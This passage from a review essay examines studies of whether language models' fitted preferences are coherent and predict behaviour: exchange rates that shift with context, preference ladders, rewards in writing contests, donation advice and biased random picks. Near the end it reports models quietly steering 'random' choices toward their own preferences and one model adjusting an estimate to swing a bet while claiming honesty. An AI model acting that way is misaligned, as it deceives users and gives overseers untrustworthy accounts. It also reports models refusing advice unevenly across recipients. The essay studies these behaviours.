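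The second experiment used 50 outcomes, including deaths averted in seven world regions, sums of money, animals saved and a nuclear war. Each model chose between every pair of outcomes 20 times in each context, and the researchers fitted a separate Thurstonian model for each context. The rankings were broadly similar, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But on average 60.8 per cent of a model's outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts.

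Both figures can be true because the list of outcomes ranges from nuclear war to a cure for Alzheimer's disease. If 48 of the 50 outcomes each moved four places, the correlation would still be 0.96. Among outcomes about human life, the correlation between the two least similar contexts averaged only 0.71, compared with 0.92 among world events. Some of these changes in order matter. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, for six of the seven regions it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death there. It did so for two regions when writing the video script and for none in the other contexts.

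Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the task changes a model's preferences or only its prediction of what the user wants to read. A ghostwriter who praises Kenya in a video script and Switzerland in an essay may not have changed their opinion of either country. But there is no special reason to treat answers to the neutral question as a model's real opinion. That question moved all five models towards richer countries, relative to each model's own average, and changed the ranking of outcomes more than any other context except the Reddit post. Fitting a separate utility function for each context would remove the conflict between contexts but, like splitting options by menu, would give no prediction for a new context such as legal advice.

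### How far the exchange rates moved

To calculate exchange rates, Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" to zero in every context and divided one outcome's utility by another's. If saving a life has a utility of 2 and receiving $1 million has a utility of 1, the rate is 2. For each pair of outcomes, they then divided the highest rate across the five contexts by the lowest. The median of these ratios was 1.69 for the small Llama model and 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it averaged 2.47 over the models. Rates between money and a human life typically varied by a factor of about 1.9.

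The factor of 2.47 is the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest across five contexts. Between two contexts picked at random, the typical factor was 1.55. Sampling error also pushes the highest and lowest rates apart. If each rate were off by about 10 per cent at random, the highest of five would usually exceed the lowest by about a quarter. The errors would have to be nearly 40 per cent to produce a factor of 2.47, which is a large error given that each outcome appeared in 980 choices per context.

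The zero point is a more serious complication. Suppose that in another context the model's utility for "no change" rises by 0.4 while its utilities for the life and the money stay the same. After the analyst resets "no change" to zero, the life has a utility of 1.6 and the money 0.6, so the rate rises from 2 to 2.67. The model would still choose the life over the money exactly as often as before. Dividing by a utility close to zero also turns small shifts in utility into large shifts in the rate, which probably explains why the rates for the least stable tenth of pairs changed by a factor of 22 or more.

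Some of the movement may therefore come from the reference point rather than from how the model compares the two goods. Even so, a rate measured with the neutral question is a poor guide to other tasks, so finding out how a model trades lives against money in news articles requires testing it on news articles.

### Improving an outcome step by step

The preference order can also fail when the question stays the same and the outcomes change. If a model chooses receiving an ordinary generator over some other outcome, it should also choose receiving an excellent generator over that outcome. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this in *Incoherent Values?*. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, which made a seven-step ladder. They kept the 100 of 146 ladders that passed an audit by GPT-5.5.

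Each model then chose between every step of every ladder and 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times per pair, with each option listed first in half the trials. For one ladder and one alternative, this gives a curve of seven win rates. The researchers call the curve monotone if the win rate never falls as the outcome improves. Each model produced 3,000 curves. This table gives the share that were monotone, the share with a statistically significant upward trend, and how often the model picked the better step when it compared two steps of the same ladder directly:

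| Model | Monotone curves | Significant upward trend | Better step chosen directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano, no reasoning | 25.3% | 86.1% | 95.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, reasoning | 58.2% | 76.8% | 98.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, no reasoning | 54.1% | 82.3% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, reasoning | 74.3% | 70.0% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 41.3% | 77.2% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning | 58.6% | 66.3% | 99.4% |
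| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning | 80.1% | 58.0% | 98.2% |
| Average of all 16 versions tested | 59.5% | 77.2% | 97.3% |

The models almost always recognized the better step when they saw two steps together. But their choices against a third outcome didn't always follow that order. For example, a model might prefer step 5 to step 4, step 4 to the alternative, and the alternative to step 5. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier studies may have overstated how coherent the models' values are.

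We can't judge how bad a score of 59.5 per cent is without knowing how easily a curve can fail. A curve fails if it dips even once, such as when the model picks the outcome 20 times out of 20 at one step and 19 times at the next. If a chooser took the ladder's outcome over the alternative with a probability of 95 per cent at every step, independently each time, her preferences would be perfectly stable, but fewer than 2 per cent of her curves would be monotone. The researchers reduced this kind of noise by setting the models' randomness to zero, and they report that most individual choices were decisive, so the noise can't explain most of the failures.

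The failures could involve few wrong comparisons, though. A curve contains 21 pairs of steps, and one pair in the wrong order is enough to make it fail. If each failed curve had only one such pair, about 2 per cent of all pairs would be out of order. That would be compatible with the low rate of cycles in *Utility Engineering*, especially since neighbouring steps are much more alike than two outcomes drawn at random from a varied list.

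The criterion can also be lenient, because a flat curve passes. A model that would choose any generator over an asteroid strike has a win rate of 100 per cent at every step, so its curve doesn't show whether it cares how good the generator is. Claude Opus 4.6 had unusually flat curves, which helps explain why it scored highest on monotone curves and lowest on upward trends.

Ajayi and colleagues also used less strict measures. The best-fitting monotone curve accounted for 93.2 per cent of the variation in win rates on average, although a steady fall would score as well as a steady rise. They then fitted a formula to predict each choice from the step and the alternative, and tested it on held-out data. Given one trial in which the model chose the ladder's outcome and one in which it didn't, the formula gave the first a higher probability 91.8 per cent of the time. This fell to 66.4 per cent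 when they shuffled the step numbers. Knowing the step therefore helps a good deal in predicting the models' choices, but the choices follow the order of the steps only roughly, and least reliably between neighbouring steps.

The results don't support the claim that coherence grows with size, since GPT-5.4 Mini beat the full GPT-5.4 with and without reasoning. Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models, but GLM-4.5's score fell from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent with reasoning. Some of the failures may come from the ladders. One part of the audit checked whether each step changed only the intended property, and only nine of the original 146 ladders clearly passed, so at least 91 of the 100 in the experiment were inconclusive on that point. Monotone curves were rare for religion and common for life and species, but these two categories had only one and four ladders, respectively.

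### Offering preferred outcomes as rewards

A model could pass all these tests of order and magnitude and still do nothing to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, which looks for signs of such effort, first fitted utilities to the choices of seven models in four domains: saving people of different religions, saving people from different countries, saving animals of different species, and American policies. The fit was good, with an average held-out accuracy of 94.4 per cent and no result below 88.9 per cent.

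The models then entered writing competitions. Each wrote an essay, an abstract for a grant proposal, a report on a technical failure or a translation from Chinese. According to the prompt, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the judges chose the model's entry. In one version the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three other language models compared the two entries without seeing the promised outcome, and could declare a tie.

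The researchers ran the same competition with other changes to the prompt, to check that the judges could detect better work:

| Entry | Compared with | Share of comparisons won, without ties |
|---|---|---|
| Reward from the model's top third | Reward from its bottom third | 51.2% |
| Told to make the greatest possible effort | No such instruction | 76.8% |
| Told that it is "world-class" at the task | Told that it is "skilled" | 61.2% |
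| Success would fund something harmful | No reward mentioned | 40.5% |

The uncertainty range around 51.2 per cent is 48.7 to 53.6, so the experiment rules out a large effect but not a small one. More than half of the 8,400 comparisons ended in a tie. Counting each tie as half a win for each side would lower the figure to about 50.6 per cent.

Larger differences in utility did not reliably raise the success rate. The tenth of comparisons with the widest gaps had the highest rate, at 57.3 per cent, but the rate did not rise steadily across the other tenths. Entries for preferred outcomes were also not reliably longer, richer in vocabulary or better argued than the others, whereas the instruction to try harder improved several of these features.

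### Is writing quality a fair test of motivation?

The instruction to try harder produced better work from the same models on the same tasks, so the models were not already writing as well as they could, and such a limit cannot explain why the preferred rewards failed to improve their writing. The researchers also compared the preferred rewards directly with the prompt that this instruction had improved on. The preferred rewards won 48.6 per cent of the time, so they produced no improvement over that prompt.

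Saturation is harder to rule out for tasks with right and wrong answers. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the models solved 57.7 per cent when offered a preferred reward, 59.5 per cent when offered a less preferred one and 57.3 per cent when offered none. Unless some other prompt can raise these scores, the lack of a difference is little evidence about the models' preferences.

Even the less preferred rewards may also have been important enough to call for the models' best writing. In three of the four domains, every reward saved somebody or something, so a reward ranked in the bottom third might be the life of one Norwegian, and a conscientious writer would do her best for that too. But the models also wrote no better for the most preferred rewards, some of which were a thousand human lives, than when the prompt promised nothing.

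Training offers a more plausible way to reconcile the null result with real preferences. Developers train models to do good work for whoever asks, so a model may have preferences and still show little favouritism in its work. A nurse may like one patient more than another and treat both equally well. We would learn more about her preferences from whom she chose to visit in a single free hour. Similarly, an experiment could give a model a limited amount of work to divide between two entries, each benefiting a different cause.

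*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* raises a related concern about personality questionnaires. Broad personality traits predict specific behaviour only weakly even in people, so a weak link between traits and behaviour in models may mean that researchers have compared the wrong things. The study contrasts questions about these traits with questions about whether a model intends to do one particular thing. Judging which outcome is better is likewise a rather different activity from deciding how carefully to write an essay.

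A model that writes better when told to is following an instruction, which doesn't show that it wants anything. It is more interesting that the models did worse work when success would fund something terrible. These harmful rewards appeared in the same kind of prompt as the others, so the models are unlikely to have just ignored the promised outcome. However, the researchers picked harms that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the poor entries may have been partial refusals.

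The experiment is therefore good evidence that these utilities don't act as general incentives, but much weaker evidence that a model would never act on them, particularly when it has to favour one side or can easily see how to do so.

### Advice, refusals and test scores

A model has more obvious ways to favour someone when donations are involved. Slama, Souly and colleagues (*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, 2026) measured five models' preferences among 72 possible donation recipients, using all 2,556 pairs. As a check, they had each model rank 36 of the recipients in a single answer, and the two rankings correlated at 0.91 to 0.92. They then studied how the models behaved in separate conversations.

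When a user asked which of two recipients to give to, the models' advice closely followed their own rankings, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. When the user had $100,000 to divide, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91. This shows that the rankings carry over to a similar question, but learned opinions about charities could again explain both sets of answers. The prompt for the first task also stated that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged the models to give their own opinions.

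Refusals were also related to the rankings, though less directly. The models often declined to advise, so the researchers repeated each question until they got an answer, up to 100 times. All five models tended to need more attempts for recipients they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83, although nobody had asked them to treat the recipients differently. But the rankings may not have caused the refusals, because training could make a model wary of a controversial group and also lead it to rank that group low.

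The evidence on performance was mixed. In one task, models answered yes-or-no questions about short passages for a user who was in a quiz and would donate the winnings to a named recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no clear difference. In the model with the strongest link between preference and accuracy, accuracy rose only from 88.9 per cent for the least preferred recipients to 89.5 per cent for the most preferred.

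The researchers also set longer tasks in which the models could use tools, including 16 hacking challenges. They found no significant differences, but they used only ten recipients and five attempts per task, too few to detect a small effect.

Slama and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness may suppress preferences when the task is to help a user. They think a simpler explanation is probably right, namely that the rankings are associations learned from text and were never strong enough to affect much else. They too suggest altering a model's internal activity to test for a causal link.

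### When the answer decides the outcome

Effects are clearer when a model can secure an outcome just by giving a particular answer. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) had models score 100 weekend activities, from whale watching to a slaughterhouse tour. In separate conversations, a user who couldn't decide between two of the activities asked the model to pick one at random. The correlation between an activity's score and how often the model picked it was 0.81 for GPT-5.5 and 0.68 for Claude Opus 4.7. The correlation almost disappeared when the models could use a tool that flipped a coin.

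This is stronger evidence than the donation advice, because the preference affected choices the user wanted to leave to chance. Betley and colleagues considered whether the models were picking what they thought was best for the user. Scores for the user's welfare also predicted the picks, but in most biased cases the models' own preferences predicted them better. A habit of naming appealing activities could produce the same pattern without any aim, but some models' reasoning showed them deliberately choosing the activity they preferred and then presenting the pick as random.

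Another of their tasks comes close to testing whether a model pursues the same goal when the way to reach it changes. A user asks how many spots there are on all living giraffes and mentions a bet in which the money goes to a good cause if the estimate is above a threshold and to a bad one otherwise. A second version swaps the two outcomes. To get the money to the good cause, a model has to aim high in the first version and low in the second, while an honest estimate would be the same in both.

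Most of the models shifted their estimates to some degree in the direction that would help the good cause. In one example, where a low estimate would help, Claude Opus 4.6 began at 54 million spots. It kept revising its assumptions, writing each time that it was giving an honest answer, and finished at 36 million, just under the 40 million threshold. The bias reversed with the terms of the bet, so a fixed habit of guessing high or low can't explain it.

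Two differences between the bet and the writing competition may explain the different results. The bet makes clear exactly which answers will secure the donation, and the choice is between a good cause and a bad one, not two good ones. Betley and colleagues inferred the models' moral values in this task from the biased estimates, so the task doesn't test a utility function fitted beforehand. They also don't claim that the models pursue these values in every context.

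However, in one exploratory experiment, models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. If this result holds up, the lack of extra effort in the writing competitions doesn't generalize to all tasks.

Games offer a more direct check on fitted utilities, because a player's choices determine what everyone receives. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses preferences fitted only to models' answers to predict their choices in the last round of several games. Players have no later rounds to plan for, so poor foresight can't explain a wrong prediction. The predicted and actual results differed most consistently in how much money the model itself received. Differences in the partner's payoff and in the effect on the environment varied with the game and the model.

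A wrong prediction may also mean that the model held different beliefs in the two settings. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues therefore ask a model how likely it thinks each possible state is, as well as what it would decide. They then find the penalties for different errors that best explain its decisions, given those probabilities. Suppose a model recommends a medical test in one conversation and not in another. If it thought the disease was much less likely the second time, the same penalties could explain both decisions, so its preferences need not have changed.
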